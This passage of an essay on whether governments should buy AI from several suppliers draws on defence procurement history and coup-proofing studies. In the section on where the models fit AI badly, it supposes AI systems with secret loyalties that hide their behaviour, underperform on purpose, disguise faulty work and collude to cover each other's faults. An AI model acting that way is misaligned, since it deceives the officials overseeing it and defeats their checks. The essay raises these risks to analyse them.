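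Suppose an improvement costs the incumbent supplier 10 now and will save 15 in the second period. If the supplier is sure to keep both the work and the savings, it makes the improvement. If it has an even chance of losing the work, it expects to recover only 7.5, so it doesn't. The buyer could promise to favour the incumbent when it puts the work out to bid again. The improvement becomes worthwhile if that promise raises the incumbent's chance of staying above two-thirds, but the promise also weakens the buyer's threat to replace it.

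Laffont and Tirole show that how far the buyer should favour the incumbent depends on whether a replacement would inherit the incumbent's improvements. The next supplier may benefit if the incumbent has trained the buyer's staff or organised the buyer's files, but not if it has only learned to use its own equipment better. In the 1987 version of their paper, they describe their findings on second sourcing as "relatively pessimistic" when large investments are at stake.

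The rules for American civilian agencies encourage contracts that make a departing supplier pass on what it has learned. This makes it easier for an agency to switch suppliers, but it may also discourage a supplier from learning anything expensive, such as how to fit a model to the agency's unusual records, unless the agency pays for that work directly. Paying directly seems better than favouring the incumbent to get the work done, since the agency then owns the result.

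These models assume that the buyer can keep its promises. In Laffont and Tirole's model, for example, the buyer commits in advance to a rule for replacing the incumbent. A government with annual budgets and changing leaders may not be able to make such a commitment.

### Suppliers that invite a rival

A supplier sometimes gains by making itself easier to replace. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, studied a company that is the only seller of a new product. Customers must spend money to start using the product, and once they have, the company can raise its price. Customers who expect this may refuse to start.

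Suppose a service would be worth 100 to a ministry, but the ministry must first spend 30 converting files and training staff. After it has done so, a sole supplier could charge nearly 100, leaving the ministry with a loss of almost 30. Expecting this, the ministry declines, and the supplier sells nothing. If the supplier licenses a rival first, and competition keeps the later price at 60, the ministry spends 90 in total and comes out 10 ahead. The ministry then has a reason to buy, and the supplier gets part of the business instead of none.

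This works only when the setup costs are large. Farrell and Gallini found that when setup costs are small, the company can typically make the same profit without any commitment on price.

Software companies can do something similar by opening up their technology. Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2017) describe a company that lets competitors build rival products on its software platform, and treat this as a form of second-sourcing. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is to release a model's weights or let several cloud companies host it. Either would reassure a ministry that it won't have to accept whatever price one host demands. Releasing the weights is the firmer commitment, though it covers only the version released.

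Having more than one producer can also prevent shortages. Dick (1992), in *An Efficiency Explanation for Why Firms Second Source*, found that companies that share production facilities can meet a wider range of demand and leave their customers short less often. Data from the semiconductor industry fitted his predictions. With AI, when one host runs out of computing capacity, a second could take some of the requests if the second has chips to spare.

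### Where the models fit AI badly

The cost of making each additional item is central to the economic models of weapons buying, but copying a trained AI model costs very little. A government's bill for running one depends mostly on how much computing time it uses. If two suppliers each handle half the requests, each needs about half the computing, so splitting the work barely changes the total bill.

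This changes the price the theory predicts. In the truck example, the factories could charge extra because each could make half the order for less than half the cost of the whole. If half the order cost exactly 50, the same reasoning would give quotes of 100 for the full order and 50 for half, and the army would pay only what the trucks cost to make. The tacit coordination that worried Anton and Yao would not bring the suppliers extra profit, at least not in this way.

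Preparing models for government use is different, because each supplier has to pay for its own accredited copy of the service. Suppose this raises the cost of doing half the work from 50 to 60. Two suppliers would then need at least 120 between them, and either could undercut that by offering to do everything for a little over 100. A government that always took the cheapest bid would never end up with two suppliers. It has to choose to pay for a second, and whether that is worthwhile depends again on the standby calculation. Once both suppliers have paid for accreditation, however, that cost is sunk, and they can compete for each order on roughly equal terms.

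Splitting orders among suppliers would probably discourage investment less for general-purpose AI models than for missiles. A missile maker develops its missile mainly for governments, so a smaller government order greatly reduces its reward. General-purpose models also sell to businesses and the public, so a developer that expects to lose half of one government's orders will probably still train its next model. It may be less willing to build a separate copy for a secret network, since it can't sell that copy to anyone else.

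Changing quality is a bigger difficulty. In the weapons models, a second source usually makes the same item, and the uncertainty is about its cost. AI suppliers offer different systems whose quality can change from month to month. If A stays worth 100 while B rises from 90 in January to 110 in June, B becomes the system that is hard to replace. A ministry that measured its dependence only when it signed the contracts could then be protecting itself against the wrong supplier.

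Keeping both AI systems lets a ministry use whichever is better at the time, a benefit that the weapons models mostly leave out. Suppose that each month, each system is equally likely to be worth 90 or 100, independently of the other. A ministry that always uses the same system averages 95. A ministry that can use the better one averages 97.5, because it gets 90 only when both systems are worth 90. This works only if the ministry tests the systems often and its staff can switch easily.

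Specialisation makes the ministry more dependent on both suppliers than it was when they were interchangeable. If A is better at some tasks and B at others, the two together might be worth 110. Losing A would then reduce that value by 20 instead of 10, and losing B would reduce it by 10 instead of nothing. The ministry still gets a better service, and its own Shapley value rises from 65 to about 68.

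The models also assume that every party is a company seeking profit, so the buyer can influence a supplier by rewarding it or buying elsewhere. A lower price wouldn't make an AI system with a secret loyalty, or with aims of its own, less dangerous. The threat of losing a contract might have no effect on the system, or might lead it to hide its behaviour more carefully.

A system like that could also mislead the ministry about V. If it secretly performs below its ability, the ministry will underestimate the value it could have had. If it makes faulty work look good, the ministry may think A is worth 100 when it is worth much less. The definition of indispensability still holds, since it doesn't depend on why a system might be removed, but the ministry has to estimate the values with tests run by people or systems that the suspect system can't influence.

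A ministry may want similar suppliers when it is checking prices but different ones when it is checking answers. In the model by Demski and colleagues, the buyer benefits because the two suppliers' costs are related, so one supplier's costs are a good guide to the other's. But if two AI systems share a hidden flaw, comparing their answers makes both look sound.

A and B might not need their companies' consent to act as a bloc either. Even if the companies competed fiercely, the systems could act together, for example by covering up each other's faults. The ministry would then believe it had the protection of two suppliers when it was facing one party.

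### Dependence on AI as a whole

Buying from several suppliers can make each AI system replaceable while AI as a whole remains irreplaceable. In the original example, the ministry loses 10 without A and nothing without B, but it loses 100 without both. However many suppliers it adds, it still loses 100 if something removes all the systems at once, such as a chip shortage, a court order or a flaw they all share.

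Successful multi-sourcing might even increase this dependence, because officials who know they can replace any one supplier may feel comfortable giving AI more work. If A and B each become twice as valuable, the ministry loses 20 without A, which may still be tolerable, but 200 without both.

Being able to work without AI protects the ministry in a different way. Suppose its staff could produce 40 by older methods. If A were the only supplier, the ministry and A would divide the remaining gain of 60, and the ministry would get its 40 plus half of the 60, or 70. That is more than the 65 it got by adding B. It would still get 70 if A and B acted as a bloc, and 40 if both disappeared.

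The ministry has to pay for this as well. People forget methods they don't use, so it would probably have to set aside time for staff to practise them.

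## The record of dual-sourced weapons and rockets

Economic theory doesn't settle whether a second supplier will save a government money. The United States has bought missiles, jet engines and rocket launches from rival suppliers for decades, and the results have varied a good deal. They also depend on what the buyer wanted, because a second supplier that never lowers prices enough to cover its cost may still produce a better engine, or launch a satellite when the first supplier's rocket isn't ready.

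### What it costs to split an order

As a factory makes more of an item, the average cost usually falls because workers speed up and engineers find better methods. Analysts describe this with a learning curve. On a "90 percent" curve, the average cost falls by 10 percent each time total output doubles.

Suppose the average cost of an engine falls 10 percent each time a company doubles its output, and one company can make an air force's whole order of 1,000 engines at an average cost of 100. If two companies make 500 each, their average cost is 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111. If prices follow costs, the air force pays 11 percent more. Competition would have to cut prices by 10 percent, from 111 to 100, to offset that increase.

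Competition must cut prices more when the curve is steeper, by 20 percent on an 80 percent curve but only 5 percent on a 95 percent curve. Giving one company a larger share doesn't help much. If one makes 700 engines and the other 300 on a 90 percent curve, the average cost is still about 110, because the smaller producer gets so little practice.

The air force also has to pay to qualify the second company. A single company would have made the whole order for 100,000. If tools and tests for a second one cost 5,000, the air force has 95,000 left for engines that would otherwise cost about 111,000, so prices must now fall by about 14.5 percent for it to break even.

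Adding a second company late costs even more. Suppose the first company has already made 1,000 engines at an average cost of 100. If making another 1,000 would lower its overall average to 90, those engines would cost 80 each. If a newcomer makes half of them instead, their average cost rises to about 97, because the newcomer's early engines are expensive to make. Competition must then cut prices by about 17 percent to bring the average back to 80.

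This assumes that having a rival doesn't change how fast either company learns. A company that fears losing work might learn faster, which is one way competition could pay for itself.

### The Great Engine War

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the engines for both of the US Air Force's new fighters, the twin-engined F-15 and the single-engined F-16. The engine, the F100, produced about eight times its own weight in thrust, twice the ratio of the best fighter engines before it.

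The F100 had two serious faults. In some conditions the flow of air through the engine broke down and did not recover, so the pilot had to shut the engine off and restart it in flight. An F-15 pilot could usually rely on the other engine, but the F-16 had only one. The F100 also wore out quickly and was expensive to maintain.

In *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a case study for the research organisation RAND, Camm attributes the wear partly to the engine's success. With so much power available, pilots changed their tactics and moved the throttle between low and high far more often than the designers had expected. Pratt & Whitney's engineers had warned early on that maintenance would be expensive, but Air Force officials had told them to get the thrust first.

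Pratt & Whitney therefore argued that it had delivered what the Air Force ordered, and offered to help fix both faults if the Air Force paid for all the work. The two sides could not agree, and in 1979 strikes at the company's subcontractors threatened to leave new fighters without engines. Drewes (1987), in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, thinks the Air Force would probably have stayed with Pratt & Whitney if the company had seemed to be making a real effort. Drewes was an Air Force colonel who wanted the service to get some credit, so his account of the company's attitude calls for some caution. But Camm also says the company's hard bargaining turned officials against it.

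General Electric had lost the competitions to power the new fighters. In 1975 it built a demonstration fighter engine from parts of its existing designs, mainly its engine for the B-1 bomber, and spent at least $20 million of its own money on it. In February 1979 the Air Force gave the company $79.7 million to develop and test the engine, which became the F110. Officials hoped for an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's F100, and they also wanted the threat of competition to make Pratt & Whitney more cooperative.

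By Camm's count, the Air Force eventually spent $330 million developing the F110. It would have expected to pay about $1.5 billion for an entirely new engine. The F110 cost less to develop because General Electric reused the core of the bomber engine, which had already gone through years of testing. Over the same period, the Air Force paid Pratt & Whitney to improve the F100.

Pratt & Whitney lobbied Congress to cut off its rival's funding, but this only hardened the Air Force's support for the F110. In December 1982 the company instead offered almost 2,300 improved engines at a fixed price, with warranties, and claimed that the government would save about $3 billion. According to Drewes, the company had refused such terms in 1977 and 1978.

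General Electric's engine was still about four years from reaching a squadron, so the prospect of a rival seems to have been enough to improve Pratt & Whitney's terms. The company's disappointing commercial sales probably contributed as well. The offer was less generous than it looked. One general complained that the warranties would apply only after the Air Force had paid to finish several improvements. The Air Force rejected the offer and went ahead with the competition.

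### How the Air Force divided the order

In May 1983 the Air Force invited bids for about 2,000 engines over six years. It asked each company to quote prices for the whole order and for shares of 75, 50 and 25 percent. The Air Force could commit for several years, or buy one year at a time and change the shares as it went.

The bidders also had to offer an unusually strong warranty. For three years or 1,000 flight hours, the company would repair any defect or pay for the repair. For eight years or 3,000 cycles of combat-style use, it would cover the parts that burn the fuel and drive the engine. It would also repair or replace any engine that lost more than 2 percent of its thrust or burned over 5 percent more fuel than specified.

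The Air Force also objected to the price of spare parts. Pratt & Whitney had offered it a type of nozzle part for $2,469 each, while a small New York manufacturer offered the same part for $1,395. The Air Force therefore demanded the technical data it would need to buy parts from other companies. General Electric went further and promised to find and train alternative manufacturers itself.

Pratt & Whitney's offer was excellent for the whole order of fighter engines but very poor for anything less. Officials told Congress that if they bought even one engine fewer, the warranty would cost about three times what they expected to spend on the engines in use. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the two companies' bids were comparable for the whole order, but that General Electric's was better for a split order, mainly because of the warranty.

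Anton and Yao's auction model allows for this way of blocking a split. The tactic failed here because the Air Force had another good offer for the whole order, and because officials were willing to pay something to keep both companies in business. The secretary of defence and the Air Force secretary almost gave Pratt & Whitney none of the order, but others persuaded them that a small share would keep the competition going.

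In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric for F-16s and 40 from Pratt & Whitney for F-15s. It had already bought another 120 from Pratt & Whitney for that year without a competition. Pratt & Whitney, which newspapers treated as the loser, therefore still had nearly 60 percent of the year's business.

The shares changed again in later rounds. For the 1988 budget year, Pratt & Whitney won 55 percent of the order and General Electric 45 percent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders* reported. Both companies had offered lower prices and better warranties. Pratt & Whitney nevertheless lost business elsewhere because of the 1984 award. Days after that award, the US Navy picked a version of the F110 for its F-14 fighters, and Israel and Turkey soon chose the F110 for new F-16s.

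### What the competition changed

Camm gives figures for the original F100, the F110 and the improved F100 that Pratt & Whitney entered in the competition:

| Measure | Original F100 | General Electric F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls that required a restart, per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Hours of maintenance per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
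| Support cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Both companies achieved these large gains. However, the figures date from 1986, when the new engines first reached squadrons, so they must rest largely on tests and forecasts. Camm found that the engines later worked as expected.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from competition. The Air Force was already paying Pratt & Whitney to fix the F100's faults, and some of that work would have gone ahead without a rival. Participants told Camm that both companies would have designed the same engines without the warranties. They thought the warranties helped mainly by making each company reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. AI buyers have a similar problem, because a developer knows more about its model's weaknesses than its customers do.

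The case offers less evidence about continuity of supply. General Electric needed more than seven years to go from its first development contract to a working squadron. Its engine, the F110, did not originally fit the F-15, and engineers had to move some external equipment to make it slimmer. For most of those years, the Air Force had a better bargaining position but no replacement engine. If Pratt & Whitney had stopped supplying engines in 1980, the F110 could not have taken over.

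### The F-35's second engine

From the start, the Pentagon planned a similar competition for the F-35, also called the Joint Strike Fighter. Pratt & Whitney would make the F135 engine, General Electric and Rolls-Royce would make the F136, and either would fit any F-35. The Pentagon then decided that a second engine wasn't worth the money and left it out of its 2007 budget request. Congress kept paying for it and ordered independent studies.

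GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) estimated that keeping the F136 would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, mostly because each company would build fewer engines and so learn less about making them efficiently. If the companies split production equally, GAO expected the engines to cost $3 billion more than the $17.6 billion expected with a single supplier. That is an increase of about 17 percent, the same kind of penalty as in the learning-curve example.

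GAO calculated that competition would pay for itself if it saved 12.3 percent with an equal split, or 10.3 percent with a 70–30 split. It considered savings of at least that size reasonable to expect, because Air Force data from the first four years of the Great Engine War suggested savings of about 21 percent over the engines' lifetimes. When GAO updated its analysis in 2010, the extra cost had risen to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion, but the break-even point had barely changed.

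IDA's *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) was much less favourable, putting the extra cost at $8.8 billion. If the two companies competed only to make the engines, competition would have to cut production costs by 40 percent to pay for itself. IDA thought this implausible because it put the savings from past engine competitions at 11 to 18 percent. If the companies also competed to maintain the engines, the required saving would fall to 18 percent of production and support costs combined.

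Support costs explain much of the gap. GAO assumed that two kinds of engine would cost no more to maintain than one, while IDA expected support to cost an extra $4.6 billion over several decades. The Pentagon would need separate engineering teams and software for each design, roughly doubling these fixed costs no matter how few engines of each kind it flew. IDA's approach seems more realistic, and it leaves a weak financial case for a second engine. Competition would have had to match the best result IDA had found, and to do so in maintenance as well, where there was no record of what competition could save.

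Support costs are also the part of the engine case that applies most directly to AI, because every model needs its own accreditation, whatever share of the requests it handles.

Advisory groups that reported in 1998 and 2002 found that the F136 would bring only marginal cost benefits, but clear benefits in readiness and in contractors' responsiveness to the government. The F135 was developed from the engine in the F-22, the Air Force's other modern fighter, and GAO warned that almost the entire fighter fleet could come to depend on similar engine cores from one company. A fault in the shared design could then ground both kinds of aircraft, a common-cause failure, although GAO considered fleet-wide groundings unlikely.

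The last argument was over how much the Pentagon would have to spend before the two companies could compete, which the Pentagon put at $2.9 billion by 2016. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2010) described this as a rough projection that relied heavily on a 2007 analysis. The Pentagon had assumed it would have to buy from both companies for four years before they could compete on price, but in the Great Engine War, General Electric's price had become competitive after one year. The Pentagon replied that its figure was as likely to be too low as too high.

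Ash Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told Congress that his department hadn't "been able to substantiate those hypothesized savings", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congress stopped funding the F136 in 2011. Many officials thought that immediate budget pressure had outweighed the long-term benefits, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, an article in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*.

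### The F-35 with one supplier

Pratt & Whitney has been the F-35's only engine supplier ever since. All 123 engines it delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 155 days, up from 68 days in 2023, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise*.

The contracts include fees to encourage timely delivery, but GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* found that the company had earned millions of dollars from them while delivering late. The company could get part of the fee for an engine delivered two months late. For three production lots it received 56, 78 and 37 percent of the available fees, according to Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of military spending. The Pentagon told GAO in February 2026 that it would review the fees and expected to finish in September.

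The F-35's cooling system also draws more air from the engine than the engine's designers planned, which makes it run hotter and wear faster. GAO estimates that this will add $38 billion to the aircraft's lifetime cost, though the F-35 program office expects an upgrade to avoid most of that, according to Breaking Defense's *Pratt & Whitney F135 engine undergoes accelerated mission testing*.

The cancellation of the F136 may not explain all of these problems, because nobody knows how that engine would have performed. Its makers might also have had trouble with their suppliers and delivered late. The demand for extra cooling comes from the aircraft, so it would probably have strained either engine. The effect of losing the competition is clearer in the fees. A buyer with two approved engines can order more from whichever company delivers on time, whereas the Pentagon has to rely on contract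 payments and penalties to influence a company it can't replace.

The Pentagon later considered an entirely new engine for the F-35 but decided against it. Officials who spoke anonymously to the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal* said the main reasons were cost and the wish to keep the same engine in all three versions of the aircraft. Development and integration alone would have cost $6.7 billion. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $2.9 billion the Pentagon declined to spend in 2010, but it suggests that a second source is expensive to recreate after a government has dropped it.

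### Why estimates of the savings disagree

Analysts estimate what competition saves by comparing the price a buyer paid with the price a single supplier would have charged. They cannot observe the second price, so they estimate it, usually from a learning curve.

Suppose a company has made 1,000 missiles at an average price of 100 when a rival joins, and the overall average is 85 by the time the two have made 2,000. Two analysts can agree on every price the buyer paid and still disagree about how much the buyer saved. An analyst who thinks the first company was on a 90 percent curve would have expected its average to fall to 90 without the rival, and so finds a saving of about 6 percent. Another who assumes a 95 percent curve would have expected 95, and finds a saving of about 11 percent.

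The savings from the Great Engine War were especially hard to measure because the engines changed when the competition began. Pratt & Whitney's improved F100 contained new parts that the factory had to learn to make, so its costs started again from a higher point on the learning curve. Woolsey and colleagues adjusted for this, and also compared General Electric's prices with what the older F100 would probably have cost. They found significant savings with both methods. The range of 11 to 18 percent comes from these results and a second case, in which Pratt & Whitney built a General Electric engine for the Navy.

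The Air Force's own data showed savings of nearly 30 percent on purchases in the first four years. GAO explains that these figures compare actual costs with the program's baseline estimate. If that estimate was too high, the figures overstate the savings. The lower range deserves more weight because it starts from prices companies had charged.

Estimates also differ in which costs they include. In 1986 Norman Augustine, an executive at the weapons maker Martin Marietta, said that competition cut the gross price by 28 percent on average when the buyer used it properly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pros and Cons of Competition*. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech paper, examined four missile programs and concluded that the government had lost money on all of them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a gross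 figure leaves out what the buyer spends on the second source, and Augustine was describing competitions that suited the product. As a counterexample, he cited a program that used two contractors even though there wasn't enough work to keep one factory busy.

Another problem is that officials don't choose programs for competition at random. They might add a second supplier to a program when the first is performing badly, and its costs may be high for reasons unrelated to competition. A simple comparison with other programs would then make the second supplier look like a waste of money. If officials instead pick the programs where competition is most likely to work, the same comparison would make competition look more effective than it would be in other programs.

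Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, tried to correct for this with data on tactical missiles over time. He found that the government brought in a second supplier more often after the first had shown quality problems, as with the F100, and in programs where the two suppliers would struggle to coordinate their prices. High costs did not prompt the decision. After he allowed for these differences, having two suppliers significantly reduced what the government paid.

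This is probably the best statistical evidence in favour of dual sourcing, but it comes from one kind of weapon and from programs in which officials could choose whether to add a supplier. A rule that required two suppliers everywhere would include the programs that officials had good reasons to keep with one, so the savings might be smaller.

Savings also depended on how complex the missile was. In his earlier paper, Lyon found no apparent savings for simple missiles. For complex ones, adding a second supplier sped up learning but lost some economies of scale, and unit costs were not lower until the seventh year. He did not settle whether the savings covered the cost of transferring the technology to the second company. AI developers replace their models much more often than every seven years, so a government would have to count on savings that carried over from one generation of models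 to the next.

RAND's *Determining When Competition Is a Reasonable Strategy for the Production Phase* (2009), part of its work on aircraft and other weapons, also cautions against assuming that a second producer will save money in every purchase. *Keep the Process Natural*, from the defence think tank CSBA, reports that studies by RAND and CSBA found that competition can raise costs when the buyer must invest heavily up front. The F110 was a favourable case in this respect because it reused most of an existing bomber engine.

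### Two rockets, two companies

Rocket launches show more clearly what a second supplier can do when the first one isn't ready. A government that can't launch a spy satellite or replace a navigation satellite has no older method to use instead. Since 2003, US law has made it national policy to keep at least two rockets, or families of rockets, that can each launch any national security satellite.

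The law calls for two kinds of rocket, but one company can supply both. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their government launch businesses in a joint company, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which owned both rocket families. The Air Force could still use one rocket if the other failed, but until it certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 for national security missions in 2015, it had no other supplier if ULA raised its prices.

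One of ULA's rockets, the Atlas V, also used a Russian engine. ULA was performing well, but after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted the use of that engine for military launches, and ULA set out to replace both of its rockets with a new one, the Vulcan.

In 2020 the military chose ULA for about 60 percent of its next set of launches and SpaceX for about 40 percent. ULA's Vulcan rocket was late. It first flew in January 2024, and the Space Force did not certify it for national security missions until March 2025, so satellites assigned to it had to wait.

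The Space Force moved a GPS satellite from the Vulcan rocket to a Falcon 9 and launched it in December 2024, less than five months after deciding to switch. Preparing such a launch normally takes about two years. It switched another GPS satellite the same way and launched it in May 2025. SpaceX had already launched several satellites of this type, so engineers knew how to fit them to the rocket. The Falcon 9 was also flying regularly, so SpaceX could find a rocket at short notice. A newly certified company with no rockets to spare could not have done this, even with the same contract.

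SpaceX's success made it the larger supplier. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 future missions among three companies. SpaceX got 28, ULA got 19, and Blue Origin, which had flown its New Glenn rocket only once, got 7. SpaceX's share of planned missions thus rose from about 40 percent to just over half. SpaceX was even more important than its share indicates, because ULA's Vulcan rocket had only just been certified and New Glenn had not been certified yet.

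Two months later, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, fell out publicly with President Trump. On 5 June Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which carries astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

NASA had tried to avoid this kind of dependence by hiring both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry its astronauts. But Boeing's Starliner had so much trouble on its first crewed flight, in 2024, that NASA brought the two astronauts home on SpaceX's Dragon. When Musk made his threat, NASA still had contracts with both companies, but only SpaceX had a spacecraft ready to carry a crew.

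## Rulers who balance one armed force against another

A rocket company can refuse to launch a satellite, but soldiers who stop obeying a government can also overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup often build up a second armed force outside the army's command, so that neither force can seize power without expecting a fight. Political scientists have compared the results of this practice, called counterbalancing, in many countries. Their findings are directly relevant to "balance of production", Forethought's proposal that several companies should supply an army's autonomous weapons.

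A counterweight serves a different purpose from a second source. The Air Force wanted General Electric's engine to power the same fighters as Pratt & Whitney's, whereas a ruler expects his palace guard only to block the army, not to take over the defence of the border.

### Parallel forces in Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who took power there in 1970, was still president almost thirty years later. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Asad, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family became so hard to overthrow.

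All three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of groups they trusted, and each kept a parallel military force. In Quinlivan's account, such a force can be smaller than the army and need not be able to win a civil war. But it must be strong enough to stop disloyal troops near the capital, and it must take orders from the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry. It also needs the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that officers planning a coup have to take it into account, and its soldiers have to believe they could win.

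The Saudi government put its regular army in bases near the borders. It recruited the National Guard from tribes that had stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929, and placed the guard's key garrisons between the army and the capital. By 1998 the guard had eight brigades to the army's nine, though it had no tank brigades.

These regimes also trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan argues that a skilled officer is more cautious about attempting a coup, because he works out how much force he would need to beat the parallel units and concludes that he must recruit more of the army. Each extra unit makes the plot harder to hide, because the number of pairs of commanders who might need to talk rises from three with three units to fifteen with six.

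Iraq's regime relied on a single security chief, Nazim Kzar, until he nearly seized power in June 1973, even though he had organised the attempt badly and had little political support. The regime then created several agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another. Quinlivan compares this to a market with "multiple sellers" of security and one demanding buyer.

He also points out that an army can endanger a ruler only by acting against him, while a security agency can bring him down simply by failing to do its job. Competition helps with this second danger, because a lazy agency risks having a rival discover the plot it missed. Similarly, autonomous weapons are dangerous if they attack, but a model that checks other models is dangerous if it fails to report a problem.

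A force built up to balance another can itself become a threat to the ruler. Iraq's Republican Guard had about one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. It eventually grew to 28 brigades and could no longer recruit only from Saddam Hussein's inner circle. After the Gulf War of 1991, the regime formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect itself from the regular Republican Guard.

Asad faced this problem with his brother Rifaat, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. The regime had created them to guard against the army. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect Rifaat. He brought in special forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce another guard unit, and the two sides confronted each other for weeks. Some religious leaders reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's units. Rifaat accepted Asad's authority when the brothers met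 in person. Asad kept power because he had more than two forces to call on and because Rifaat's soldiers were also loyal to others.

### What happens when soldiers attempt a coup

The survival of three regimes doesn't show that counterbalancing works, because the comparison leaves out rulers who tried it and fell. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, says in *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview about her research, that many earlier studies had this weakness. She therefore compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and memoirs by coup participants. The data cover who supervised each force, how it recruited and armed its members, and where it was stationed, so she could judge which forces were able to act as counterweights.

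In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had a second armed force to counterbalance the first. This could be for two reasons. Officers in separate forces rarely meet, so they may struggle to plan a coup together without arousing suspicion. Members of the second force may also fight a coup because they expect the new rulers to disband or demote them. De Bruin traced sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed, and found much more evidence that counterweights worked because some of their members were willing to resist than because they made coups harder to plan.

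The size of the army doesn't seem to account for this result. De Bruin found that military strength was only weakly linked to the success of coups and to counterbalancing, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book.

However, her evidence does not suggest that counterweights deter soldiers from attempting coups. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight. De Bruin argues that this happens because the army resents its new rival. The increase was statistically significant after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but not after they created presidential guards or militarised police.

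Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita of Mali created a militia, and soldiers overthrew him. But soldiers also overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, whose counterweight was a presidential guard, so the average result for guards is only limited reassurance.

A counterweight can provoke coup attempts and still protect a ruler. Suppose a country without one has ten attempts in a century, and five succeed. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30 percent but provokes two more attempts, an average of 3.6 will succeed and 8.4 will fail. Attempts would have to rise to about 17 for the ruler to face the same risk of being overthrown as without the guard. The additional failed coups may still harm the rest of the country. After the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, President Erdogan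 purged the military and the public service, arrested opponents and shut down media organisations.

De Bruin also found that a coup attempt was more likely to escalate into civil war when an armed counterweight existed, although few attempts led to war. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. A counterweight is effective because it resists a coup, but that resistance also spreads the fighting. A country with two fleets of armed drones would face the same risk if one fleet fought to stop the other in a city.

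### Why the statistical studies disagree

Other studies have been both more and less favourable. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) used a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and found counterbalancing effective. Powell expected it to work by making plots hard to coordinate, the explanation that De Bruin's cases supported less. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015), Böhmelt and Pilster cited another recent study that found no evidence that dividing the military made coup attempts less frequent or less successful.

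Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, examined many possible causes of coups using "extreme bounds analysis", which repeats a statistical test with different combinations of other factors to see whether a result holds. Gutmann later wrote that his research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He thought this agreed with De Bruin's results, but wanted to know how her finding on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing.

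Studies disagree partly because they examine different outcomes. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less frequent, but that rulers, who stayed in office longer, still ran a considerable risk of eventually falling to one. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied the same region and concluded that the best precautions against plots by senior officers differ from those against plots by lower-ranking combat officers.

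The finding on how often attempted coups succeed is therefore the most useful one for judging multi-sourcing, but it comes from rulers who chose when to divide their forces. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may create a new guard, and the plotters may strike anyway. The data would then show a new guard followed by an attempt, even if the guard did nothing to provoke it. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule this out.

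Counterbalancing could also look more effective than it is because of when rulers choose to do it. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research suggesting that coup-proofing succeeds only if the ruler times it well, since the army may retaliate. If rulers mostly divide their forces when the army is already weak, later coups may fail because of that weakness rather than the division.

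A guard may also change who attempts a coup. If it deters careful officers but not reckless ones, a larger share of attempts will fail even if the guard never fires a shot. Powell tried to account for the fact that only some plots become attempts, but no statistical model can fully replace an experiment that assigns guards to rulers at random.

### The cost in fighting power

This protection weakens rulers' armies in war. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal, but Syria kept its T-62s with a guard force and two divisions behind the front and launched its first assault without them. On the third day, the guard seems to have lost many of its new tanks in a single attack by two battalions. Quinlivan reports that Israeli officers rated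 the guard's performance "very mediocre".

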